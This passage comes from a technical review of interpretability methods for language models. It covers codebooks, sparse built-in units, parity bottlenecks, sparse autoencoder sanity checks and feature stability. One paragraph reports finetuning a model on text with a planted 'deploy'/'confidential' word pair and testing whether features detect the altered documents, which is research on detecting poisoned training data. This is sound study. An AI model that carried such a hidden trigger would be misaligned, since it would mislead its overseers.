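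Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active only on particular states. For example, one code in a feedforward layer was active on the 0 in "40". When such a code was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average. They compared each code with the neuron that best identified the same state, setting the neuron's threshold to catch the same share of the state's occurrences. The best neurons averaged 70.5%.

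Replacing the feedforward codes for one state with the codes for another moved the model's predictions almost all the way to those appropriate for the new state. Changing the codes in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, which suggests that several feedforward layers store the state together.

In later layers, states shared more codes, and states that shared a code tended to have similar next-token probabilities. These codes seem to represent the likely next token more than the machine's current state. A label such as "state 40" may therefore be right in one layer and wrong in another.

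The clearest codes come from a model that does the task badly. Allowing only one active code per codebook, in both the attention and feedforward steps, cut valid transitions from 96.8% to 63.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. A version with 128 active codes per codebook reached 95.8%, but the 97.1% precision does not apply to that version or to the model in the frozen control, which had codebooks only on its attention heads.

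The comparison with neurons also doesn't show that finetuning improved the codes. Codes were better units than neurons, with 97.1% precision, but under superposition single neurons should be poor detectors, and almost any larger dictionary could do better. The original model usually makes valid transitions, so its hidden states must contain the current state in some form. A probe might recover it almost perfectly, and an SAE might find a separate feature for each state, but the study tested neither. Calculating the same precision for the frozen model's codes would have been a direct test.

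### Codebooks in a 410-million-parameter model

The largest codebook model started as Pythia 410M, an open language model, which the team finetuned on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, feedforward codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
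| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The team studied the version with eight active codes per head, which predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. In a speed test at this size, codebooks cut tokens generated per second by 51% to 69%, depending on how the software searched for the nearest codes.

Some codes had clear meanings, such as months, names that start with B, or years in the 2000s. The team wrote text-matching rules for a set of these and found that the codes followed the rules with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the codes, because they wrote the rules for codes that already looked clear. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, they add that many codes in this model "appear uninterpretable at a glance". They don't report what share of the codes are readable.

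To steer the model, they looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, chose by hand those that seemed to represent a topic, and switched them on at every token. In each relevant codebook, they replaced either one or all of the eight active codes. The table shows how often the generated text mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
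|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence what the model writes, but the scoring was crude. Any text containing the word "game" counted as a success for video games, and the test did not measure writing quality. It also did not compare the codes with directions found in the original, frozen Pythia, which might have steered that model equally well.

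Using several codes at once improves the model's performance but makes the codes harder to interpret, because a meaning can belong to a combination of codes. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) describes a language model with a single codebook placed after the attention output is added to the hidden state, so that information cannot bypass the codebook. Performance fell significantly with only one active code, so the design uses several.

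### Sparse units built in during pretraining

Finetuning begins with a network that already has its own way of representing text. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) instead trained the models in *TopK Language Models* from scratch, phasing in sparsity over the first 20% of training steps. In all but the last two layers, the finished models keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 entries in each hidden state and set the rest to zero. The entries they keep can take any value, so the hidden states are sparse but not discrete.

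Takahashi and colleagues argue that this removes an ambiguity in post-hoc work. If an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the SAE may have missed it or the model may never have represented it separately. When the units are part of the model, researchers can inspect them directly and follow one unit through training. The team followed a unit for the word "work", which at first responded selectively only in the lower layers and later in nearly all layers.

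Performance fell more than the study's description of "competitive" accuracy suggests. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, not far above guessing. The sparse units responded to a narrower range of tokens than an ordinary model's neurons did, but this is partly because most entries were set to zero. The study did not compare the units with an SAE.

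### The parity transformer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, do make that comparison. They trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with a bottleneck in front of every feedforward step. The bottleneck rewrites the step's input as a weighted sum of 48 features:

x̂ = Σ aᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is a feature's direction and aᵢ its strength. The feedforward step receives only x̂, scaled to the length of the original input, so nothing outside the 48 features can affect it. The attention steps still read the ordinary hidden state.

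Unusually, training never changes the directions. In the larger model, the first 2,048 directions are the individual entries of the hidden state. Another 32,768 are patterns of plus and minus signs, which the model computes from each feature's index. Storing a learned dictionary at every layer instead would increase the model from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters.

Suppose the hidden state has four entries and each feature is numbered by two binary digits, p and q. The signs of the four entries in a feature's direction depend on the parity of 0, p, q and p + q, in that order, with plus for even and minus for odd. Feature 11 then has the direction (½, −½, −½, ½), and feature 01 has (½, ½, −½, −½). Their dot product is zero, so the two features do not interfere.

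The full dictionary has more features than the hidden state has entries, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Mack and colleagues use a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. It guarantees that the dot product of any two directions has an absolute value of at most 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the number of entries, or about 0.045 for d = 2,048.

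To choose features quickly, the bottleneck keeps the 16 entries of the hidden state with the largest absolute values. Each entry has a fixed, randomly chosen set of "children" among the sign patterns. The bottleneck scores only those children and keeps the 32 with the highest scores. It also adjusts each child's score for its average and spread, because as many as 90% of the features stopped being used in early experiments without this step.

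The features keep their strengths and signs, so this bottleneck is much looser than a codebook. The choice of 16 features from 2,048 and 32 from 32,768 could alone convey up to about 494 bits, and the strengths add more. The design therefore tests sparsity in a fixed set of directions rather than strict discreteness.

It nevertheless answers one part of the question unusually clearly, because the sign patterns are arbitrary and would have no particular meaning in a frozen model that had never used them. If a pattern comes to stand for "war" or "religion", the model must have learned to arrange its hidden states to fit it. Training around the bottleneck therefore creates whatever meaning these features have, though they could still be less readable than features an SAE finds elsewhere.

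### What the parity transformer costs

The 1.3-billion-parameter model with the bottleneck was trained on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same size reached about the same loss with 3 billion, so the bottleneck model needed 6.7 times as much text. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to train on, which made the total training time about 8 times as long. The smaller model with the same type of bottleneck needed 9.4 times as much text as its ordinary counterpart and took 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times as long in total.

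Training stopped early for the ordinary models in these comparisons so that their losses would match those of the bottleneck models. An ordinary model trained on all 20 billion tokens would predict better, so the bottleneck does worsen prediction even though the benchmark scores are similar. Mack and colleagues regard the design as a middle ground between post-hoc methods and models in which most weights are zero. The latter, by an estimate they cite, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary models.

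### Comparisons with SAEs

For most of their tests, Mack and colleagues compared the parity transformer's features with SAEs fitted to a separate ordinary model, so both the model and the method of reading it differed. The version of the parity transformer they tested also had two extra training losses, one rewarding features whose strength varies and one rewarding accurate reconstruction. These losses had improved scores on interpretability tests in early experiments.

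The parity transformer had mixed results on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a handful of features to detect a labelled property. The parity transformer scored 0.802 on this test, compared with 0.786 for a top-k SAE and 0.769 for a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where it is active. The parity transformer scored 0.796 on this test, while the two SAEs scored 0.859 and 0.891.

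*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated each test on one unchanged SAE to measure how much the scores varied by chance. For sparse probing, two scores, each from a single test, had to differ by 0.012 to be distinguished from chance when the classifier used five features, and by 0.035 when it used one. The parity transformer's lead of 0.016 over the top-k SAE would pass only the first threshold. Its deficit in automated interpretation is at least 0.063, well above the threshold of 0.016. These thresholds come from a different model and exclude variation between training runs, but the deficit is better supported than the lead.

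The parity transformer also showed almost no absorption, the problem that made an SAE's feature for words starting with S fail to activate on "short". This is an advantage if it holds in other models.

The editing tests seem to favour the parity transformer more strongly. The team counted how many features they had to change to switch a model's answer, for instance from "she" to "he" after "The nurse said that". The parity transformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs on all three tasks. However, one edit to the parity transformer could replace one feature with another, while an edit to an SAE changed only one feature's strength. So the same replacement could count as one edit in the parity transformer and two in an SAE.

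The location of the edits also matters. The team chose a layer for each model by swapping activations at every token, but then edited features only at the last token. For the pronoun task, they edited layer 6 of the parity transformer and layer 1 of the ordinary model. At layer 1, the last token may have received little information about "nurse", in which case no SAE could do well. Swapping the whole hidden state at that token would show the most that any edit there could achieve.

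In the steering test, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the text expressed a target concept. The parity transformer's best average was about 0.23 and the SAE's about 0.18, both below 0.5, the score for "very subtle hints" in the instructions. Fluency fell more slowly in the parity transformer as steering became stronger. But the team steered the parity transformer at many layers and the ordinary model at one, because those settings had worked best for each model.

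In one experiment, Mack and colleagues compared built-in and SAE features from the same model. They finetuned the smaller parity transformer on text in which they had planted the word pair "deploy" and "confidential" at 1,024 places, then fitted SAEs to the finetuned model. They tested which features were better at finding 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 others. The built-in features were roughly as good as the SAE features, and particularly good in some later layers, but precision was low for both. For this task, building the features into the model saved the work of fitting SAEs but did not clearly reveal more.

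### A constraint removed after training

Applying the same reader to models trained with and without a constraint removes the remaining confusion between model and reader. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) did this with small language models trained on children's stories. During training, each model ran two versions of its computation side by side, one unrestricted and one that kept only the k highest-scoring neurons and attention units in each layer. The loss added the prediction errors of both. After training, the team removed the restriction, leaving an ordinary transformer, and fitted SAEs to its activations.

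The SAE for a model trained without the restriction used 7.22 active features on average, while those for the eight restricted models averaged 4.01 to 5.48. The reconstructions also preserved more of the restricted models' performance, scoring 0.65 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for the unrestricted model. A constraint imposed during training can therefore change what a post-hoc method finds, even if it is removed from the finished model.

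Features are not necessarily easier to interpret when fewer are active. The restricted models also predicted less well, with perplexities of 6.47 to 6.97 against 5.73 for the ordinary model, so some of them may have had less to represent. Comparing them with an ordinary model stopped early at the same perplexity would help to separate this explanation from an effect of the restriction itself. The models had 3.6 million parameters, and Ferrao and colleagues caution that the effect may not hold for larger models or more varied text.

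### Inconsistent codes in a game-playing agent

Some of the strongest evidence against the interpretability of codebooks comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS turns each image of the game into codes from a list of 512 and uses those codes to predict what will happen next.

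For each code in an image, they used Grad-CAM to estimate which pixels mattered most, and cut out those regions. If a code represented water, its cut-outs should all show water. They used a separate image-recognition network to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were. For most codes, the cut-outs were barely more similar than randomly chosen ones. A few codes did focus on grass, stone, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but some of the most consistent codes still had several distinct clusters of images.

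Pairs of codes were sometimes clearer than single ones, but the two most common pairs each appeared in only about 0.1% of images, and one appeared in a single playthrough. Eaton and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to how the agent learns. It has to reconstruct the whole image from a combination of codes, and the vector behind each code contains information from the entire image. The loss therefore doesn't push the agent to represent water with one code.

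This explanation partly applies to language models. Through attention, the vector at one token can contain information from all the text before it, and Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that was active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". The next-token loss does not require one concept per code either. In the state machine, one code per state is a natural solution because the current state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Ordinary text has no small set of states like this, which may be one reason the larger language model had so many unreadable codes.

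The numerical results apply less well to language models. IRIS's codes help to redraw an image rather than predict a word, and there are 512 in total, compared with 10,000 for each attention head in the language model. The measurement is also uncertain. The team discarded the 90% of Grad-CAM maps that were empty, and similarity between cut-outs would miss a code for something without a fixed appearance, such as danger. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues, the team did not swap codes to see how the agent's predictions changed.

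The study is good evidence against the idea that discrete codes are readable just because they are discrete. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training around them, because it has no frozen-model control. A comparable test in a language model would randomly sample codes, including those that look meaningless, and measure how consistently each is active on one kind of text, in both a finetuned and a frozen network.

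## Whether frozen-model methods recover features known in advance

Suppose an SAE fitted to an ordinary language model has one feature for football clubs and another for baseball players. Researchers can check that each feature is active on the right words, but not whether the model itself represents the two separately or has a single unit for sport, because nobody has a list of the model's own units.

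When the true features are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as how well they reconstruct hidden states, how readable their features are and how well a single feature detects a labelled property. These measures would be enough if an SAE could not score well on them without finding the right features.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts frozen at their random starting values or kept close to them. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its feature directions random and learns only which inputs should activate each feature. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps the patterns its features respond to random and learns only the thresholds and the feature directions. The soft-frozen decoder SAE can move each feature direction, but the direction's cosine similarity with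 its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features over a batch of tokens, here to an average of 160 per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in hidden states that an SAE reproduces. Sparse probing predicts each property from the single best feature for it. The causal editing test measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

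| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each baseline figure comes from the best baseline for that measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure.

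An appendix compares trained SAEs with five versions of the baselines, for two SAE types and three layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Most of the gaps are therefore larger than chance would produce, but the scores are close enough that a summary can still accurately describe them as a "match".

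The counts also need care because each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good. Some baselines were also very weak, including one that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, trained SAEs were significantly better in all six comparisons of explained variance, two of six for probing and none for editing.

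However, training can add a large part of a real feature to a soft-frozen decoder's random starting directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost perpendicular to any particular feature direction f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f therefore stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, but editing fell only to 0.681.

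The readability scores have a similar explanation. Soft-frozen features scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, the test Mack and colleagues also used, and fully trained features scored 0.90. This test depends on when a feature is active, which the soft-frozen SAE could learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

These experiments show that an SAE can do well on the usual measures even when its directions are far from any the model uses, though they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. A direct test therefore needs features that researchers know in advance.

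### Artificial data

The simplest way to know the features is to invent them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data vector as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active in each vector. The team gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

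When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and mainly recovered the most common features.

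The wrong features can reconstruct a vector well because 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, so many different sets of 20 directions can add up to nearly the same vector.

Top-k SAEs' success also depends on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on other artificial data in which a top-k SAE's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50. On real hidden states, top-k SAEs had no clear advantage over their partly random versions. Independent random directions may be a poor substitute for what a language model learns.

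### A language model with an answer key

Three members of the same team, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model whose own neurons could serve as the answer key. It has five layers and a hidden state of 256 entries, and learned from the children's stories in TinyStories. Its feedforward step computes

y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in gives each neuron an activation, ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps the K largest. Each remaining neuron multiplies its column of V_out, called its value vector, by its activation and adds the result to the output. For example, if three neurons have activations of 2, 0.5 and 1 and K is 2, the output is 2v₁ + v₃.

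The team trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, and chose one with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight are active on any token. This sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as an ordinary model with 1,024.

To measure readability, the team ran automated interpretation on 100 randomly chosen neurons, with ten active and ten inactive passages for each.

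| Model | Neurons per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |

The team also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each. One activates on loud noises, another on verbs of planning, and a third on the moral at the end of a story.

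Small groups of neurons could largely reproduce the model's predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept about 96% of that probability when all but 11 selected neurons were switched off, and about 20% when only those 11 were switched off. In 15 of 16 such examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12.

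### What the SAE and the transcoder recovered

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina then treated the neurons in the middle layer as unknown and tried to recover them with two methods. An SAE reads the feedforward step's output y and reconstructs it. A transcoder reads the step's input x and learns to predict y. Their losses are

SAE: ‖y − W_dec TopK(W_enc y)‖²

Transcoder: ‖y − W_out TopK(W_in x)‖²

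Both had 8,192 features, the same as the true number of neurons. For each neuron, the team found the learned feature whose direction was most similar to the neuron's value vector, then averaged these similarities:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ)

where vᵢ is a true value vector, rⱼ a learned direction and N the number of neurons. The table gives the averages over three seeds for several ways of choosing the active features.

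| Choice of active features | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| Top-k, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Top-k, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE every time, but neither recovered the neurons exactly. The transcoder's average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.464 to about 62 degrees. The study includes no score for a random dictionary, but 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions should score about 0.24, so the SAE is well above chance but far from an exact match. Because these scores are averages, they don't show whether a method found some neurons perfectly and missed others or found all of them roughly.

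The SAE's poor score is surprising because the data fit its assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. The encoder may be one reason for the poor score. It has to identify the right eight vectors from their sum in a single linear step followed by top-k selection, which may be impossible with so many overlapping vectors, even with a perfect dictionary.

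The transcoder has two advantages. Its input is the same vector the model uses to select neurons, and its design nearly matches that of the sparse feedforward step. The transcoder still performed better with a different number of active features or a different selection rule, either of which removes the exact match. But every version still used a linear map, a sparse selection and another linear map, as the feedforward step does. The transcoder's lead could be smaller in an ordinary model, whose feedforward steps don't select a few neurons.

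### How compression mixes meanings

The same model can be used to study how neurons acquire several meanings. The team trained an ordinary feedforward layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's sparse layer, which has 8,192. The smaller layer reproduced the sparse layer's outputs fairly well, with a normalised error of 0.078.

They then measured the average activity of each small-layer neuron when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 small-layer neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and each small-layer neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. The second figure largely follows from the first, because 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each, shared among 1,024 small-layer neurons, give 160 links per small-layer neuron.

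One small-layer neuron drew mainly on four unrelated sparse neurons, which promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share the same small-layer neurons. A small-layer neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

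Superposition predicts this, and here it happened to features learned from real text. But neurons can also be unreadable for reasons other than lack of space. The ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer had as many as the sparse model, but its readability score was only 0.667.

### Whether the neurons are the right answer

The design guarantees that eight neurons produce each output, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The main evidence that each neuron has one meaning is the readability score of 0.866, and SAEs with soft-frozen directions scored 0.88 on a similar test with a different model. Ordinary neurons scored lower on the same test as the sparse neurons, which shows that the sparse neurons are easier to describe. Some of this difference could arise simply because sparse neurons are rarely active, on about 0.1% of tokens on average. Testing only the strongest 0.1% of each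 ordinary neuron's activations would help show how much of the difference comes from rarity.

The design also doesn't guarantee that each concept has one neuron. When the model predicts "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction. But switching them off leaves about 90% of the probability of "mirror", so other neurons must also be able to produce it.

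Suppose two neurons have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are always active together with equal strength. An SAE needs only one feature, (0.71, 0.71), to describe their combined output. That feature's similarity to each neuron is 0.71, so the test counts it as an imperfect match. Some of the SAE's apparent error could come from sensible merging of this kind, but probably not all of it, because a transcoder could also merge such neurons, yet it scored much higher.

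The neurons are therefore a good reference for how the feedforward step computes its output, but a less certain one for the model's concepts. They also don't cover the full hidden state, which includes what the attention steps add. Researchers fit many SAEs to that full state.

### Concepts known from the sentence

Researchers can also control the text so that they know what each sentence contains. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Each concept is a word paired with its role, such as "actor as subject". They fitted SAEs to the frozen representations of three language models and three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector for uses such as search.

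They compared an ordinary top-k SAE with a supervised one, whose loss also rewards features for matching the known concepts. They built a third SAE from a formula, which approximates a sentence's vector as

h ≈ W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role. Their product is a matrix, vec arranges its entries in a list, and W and b are fitted to the frozen model. For example, if "actor" is (1, 2) and "subject" is (1, 0), their product has (1, 2) in its first column and zeros in its second. If "object" is (0, 1), pairing it with "actor" puts (1, 2) in the second column instead. Once Zhang and McCoy had fitted the formula, they could calculate a detector for every word-role pair without training an SAE.

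The table shows the probability that a concept's feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Built from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
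| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The top-k SAE always did worst, even where it reconstructed the vectors better. For ModernBERT, it explained 98.0% of the variance, compared with 96.8% for the supervised SAE. The frozen model contained the information in a form that a dictionary could separate, but training for reconstruction alone did not make the SAE separate it in the way people had chosen.

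The supervised SAE had the correct labels, so its success, like a probe's, does not show that "actor as subject" is one of the model's own units. The formula suggests that the model may instead combine a reusable vector for "actor" with one for "subject". There are several reasonable ways to divide a sentence into features, even when its full meaning is known.

### Different seeds, different features

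Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often produces different features, which suggests that an SAE's features are not the only correct way to divide up a hidden state. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and matched their features to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

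SAEs with about 131,000 features, fitted to one feedforward step in Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, fitted to the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, each from a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Standard SAEs were more stable than top-k ones. These results help explain why Braun and colleagues found similar features across seeds in GPT-2 small, where they used standard SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

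Features that fail to recur across SAEs can still be meaningful. One SAE had a readable feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would find useful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the rarely recurring features, even four times as many of them, harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Longer training lowered the share of rarely recurring features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

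The standard SAEs in this study were again more stable, with 81% of features recurring in nearly every run. But they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for top-k SAEs with a similar number of active features, so more stable SAEs can be less accurate.

Many of the unstable features seem to be different directions in the same subspaces. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No pair has a similarity above 0.67, so the test finds no shared features, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lay in largely the same subspaces.

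They also fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred across seeds, although their automated descriptions could still score highly. Recurrence therefore detects something about a trained model that readability scores can miss. Recurrence also limits how far the results with soft-frozen directions apply. If two directions start from unrelated random values and each moves towards the same feature f, as in 0.8r + 0.6f, their similarity would be only about 0.36. Features that recur with a similarity of 0.7 or above must have moved much further from their starting points.

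Researchers may be able to find the stable features from a single run instead of dozens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six measurements of one SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to the team's expectation.

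In the same experiment, stability depended heavily on how many features were active per token. In Pythia-70m, 64% of features recurred in all three runs with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. The hidden state has only 512 entries, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse, and most of its features were almost never active.

Finding the same feature in several SAEs does not prove that it is correct, because SAEs of one type share assumptions, and two runs on the same data in the same order are not fully independent.

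### Whether built-in features are more stable

No published experiment has measured whether readable features trained into a model recur when researchers retrain the whole model. The Sparse Transformer study used the same random seed for all 35 of its models and varied the seed, across three values, only for the SAEs and transcoders. A sparse model trained from another seed might also have a neuron for loud noises, or it might divide up the stories differently.

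Retraining a model is also a harder test than refitting an SAE to the same frozen model, where the hidden states don't change, so the 30% figure for Llama shouldn't be compared with results from retrained models. For ordinary models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how neurons' activations correlated over 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons were consistently active on the same inputs, and these usually had clear meanings. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share rises during training, from under 5% to nearly 6%.

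Comparing such shares between models of different sizes is risky. The score subtracts the best correlation with randomly mixed neurons, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that this baseline may grow with model size. A larger model could then appear to have a smaller share of recurring neurons even if the true share were the same.

The closest evidence on built-in structure comes from *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, in which Oskin (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small from different seeds and aligned them by the vectors that turn hidden states into logits. Even after this alignment, the hidden-state axes along which two models arranged their concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than random axes.

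Oskin then assigned each new run a randomly chosen set of axes and added a loss that penalised correlations between the hidden state's values along them. Seven of the eight runs trained successfully, and all seven adopted their assigned axes. Squared correlations were 3 to 28 times lower along those axes than along others, while perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

Training can therefore fix a coordinate system that would ordinarily be left to chance. If every run received the same axes, the models would probably share them. But the loss doesn't determine what each axis means, so the twelfth axis could represent tense in one run and topic in another. The same could happen in Mack and colleagues' parity transformer, whose feature directions are fixed in advance but acquire their meanings in training.

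Labeling the axes with named concepts should make their meanings more consistent. Even so, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, produced several equally accurate concept bottlenecks for images from one training process by rewarding differences between their concepts. This shows that equally accurate models can use different concepts, but because the training rewarded those differences, it doesn't show how much ordinary training runs would vary.

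A direct test would be to train two Sparse Transformers from different seeds, run both on the same stories and match neurons by when they are active. Comparing their weights would not work, because the two models could use different axes. For a fair comparison, researchers would also train two ordinary models from different seeds, fit an SAE to each and match the features in the same way. With named concepts, they could skip the matching and compare the activations of "sports" in the two runs, including on passages that mention sport only briefly.

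## Whether the model uses what a reader finds

A feature can recur in every training run and have an accurate label without affecting anything the model writes. In the verb example, a probe could tell whether a sentence was a question, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" did not depend on that. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers first checked the probe and later intervened on the model.

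### Checking the probe

A probe may do well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. Grammatical information in the hidden states cannot help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise a label for each word. They defined

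selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could do almost as well by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on real parts of speech almost unchanged.

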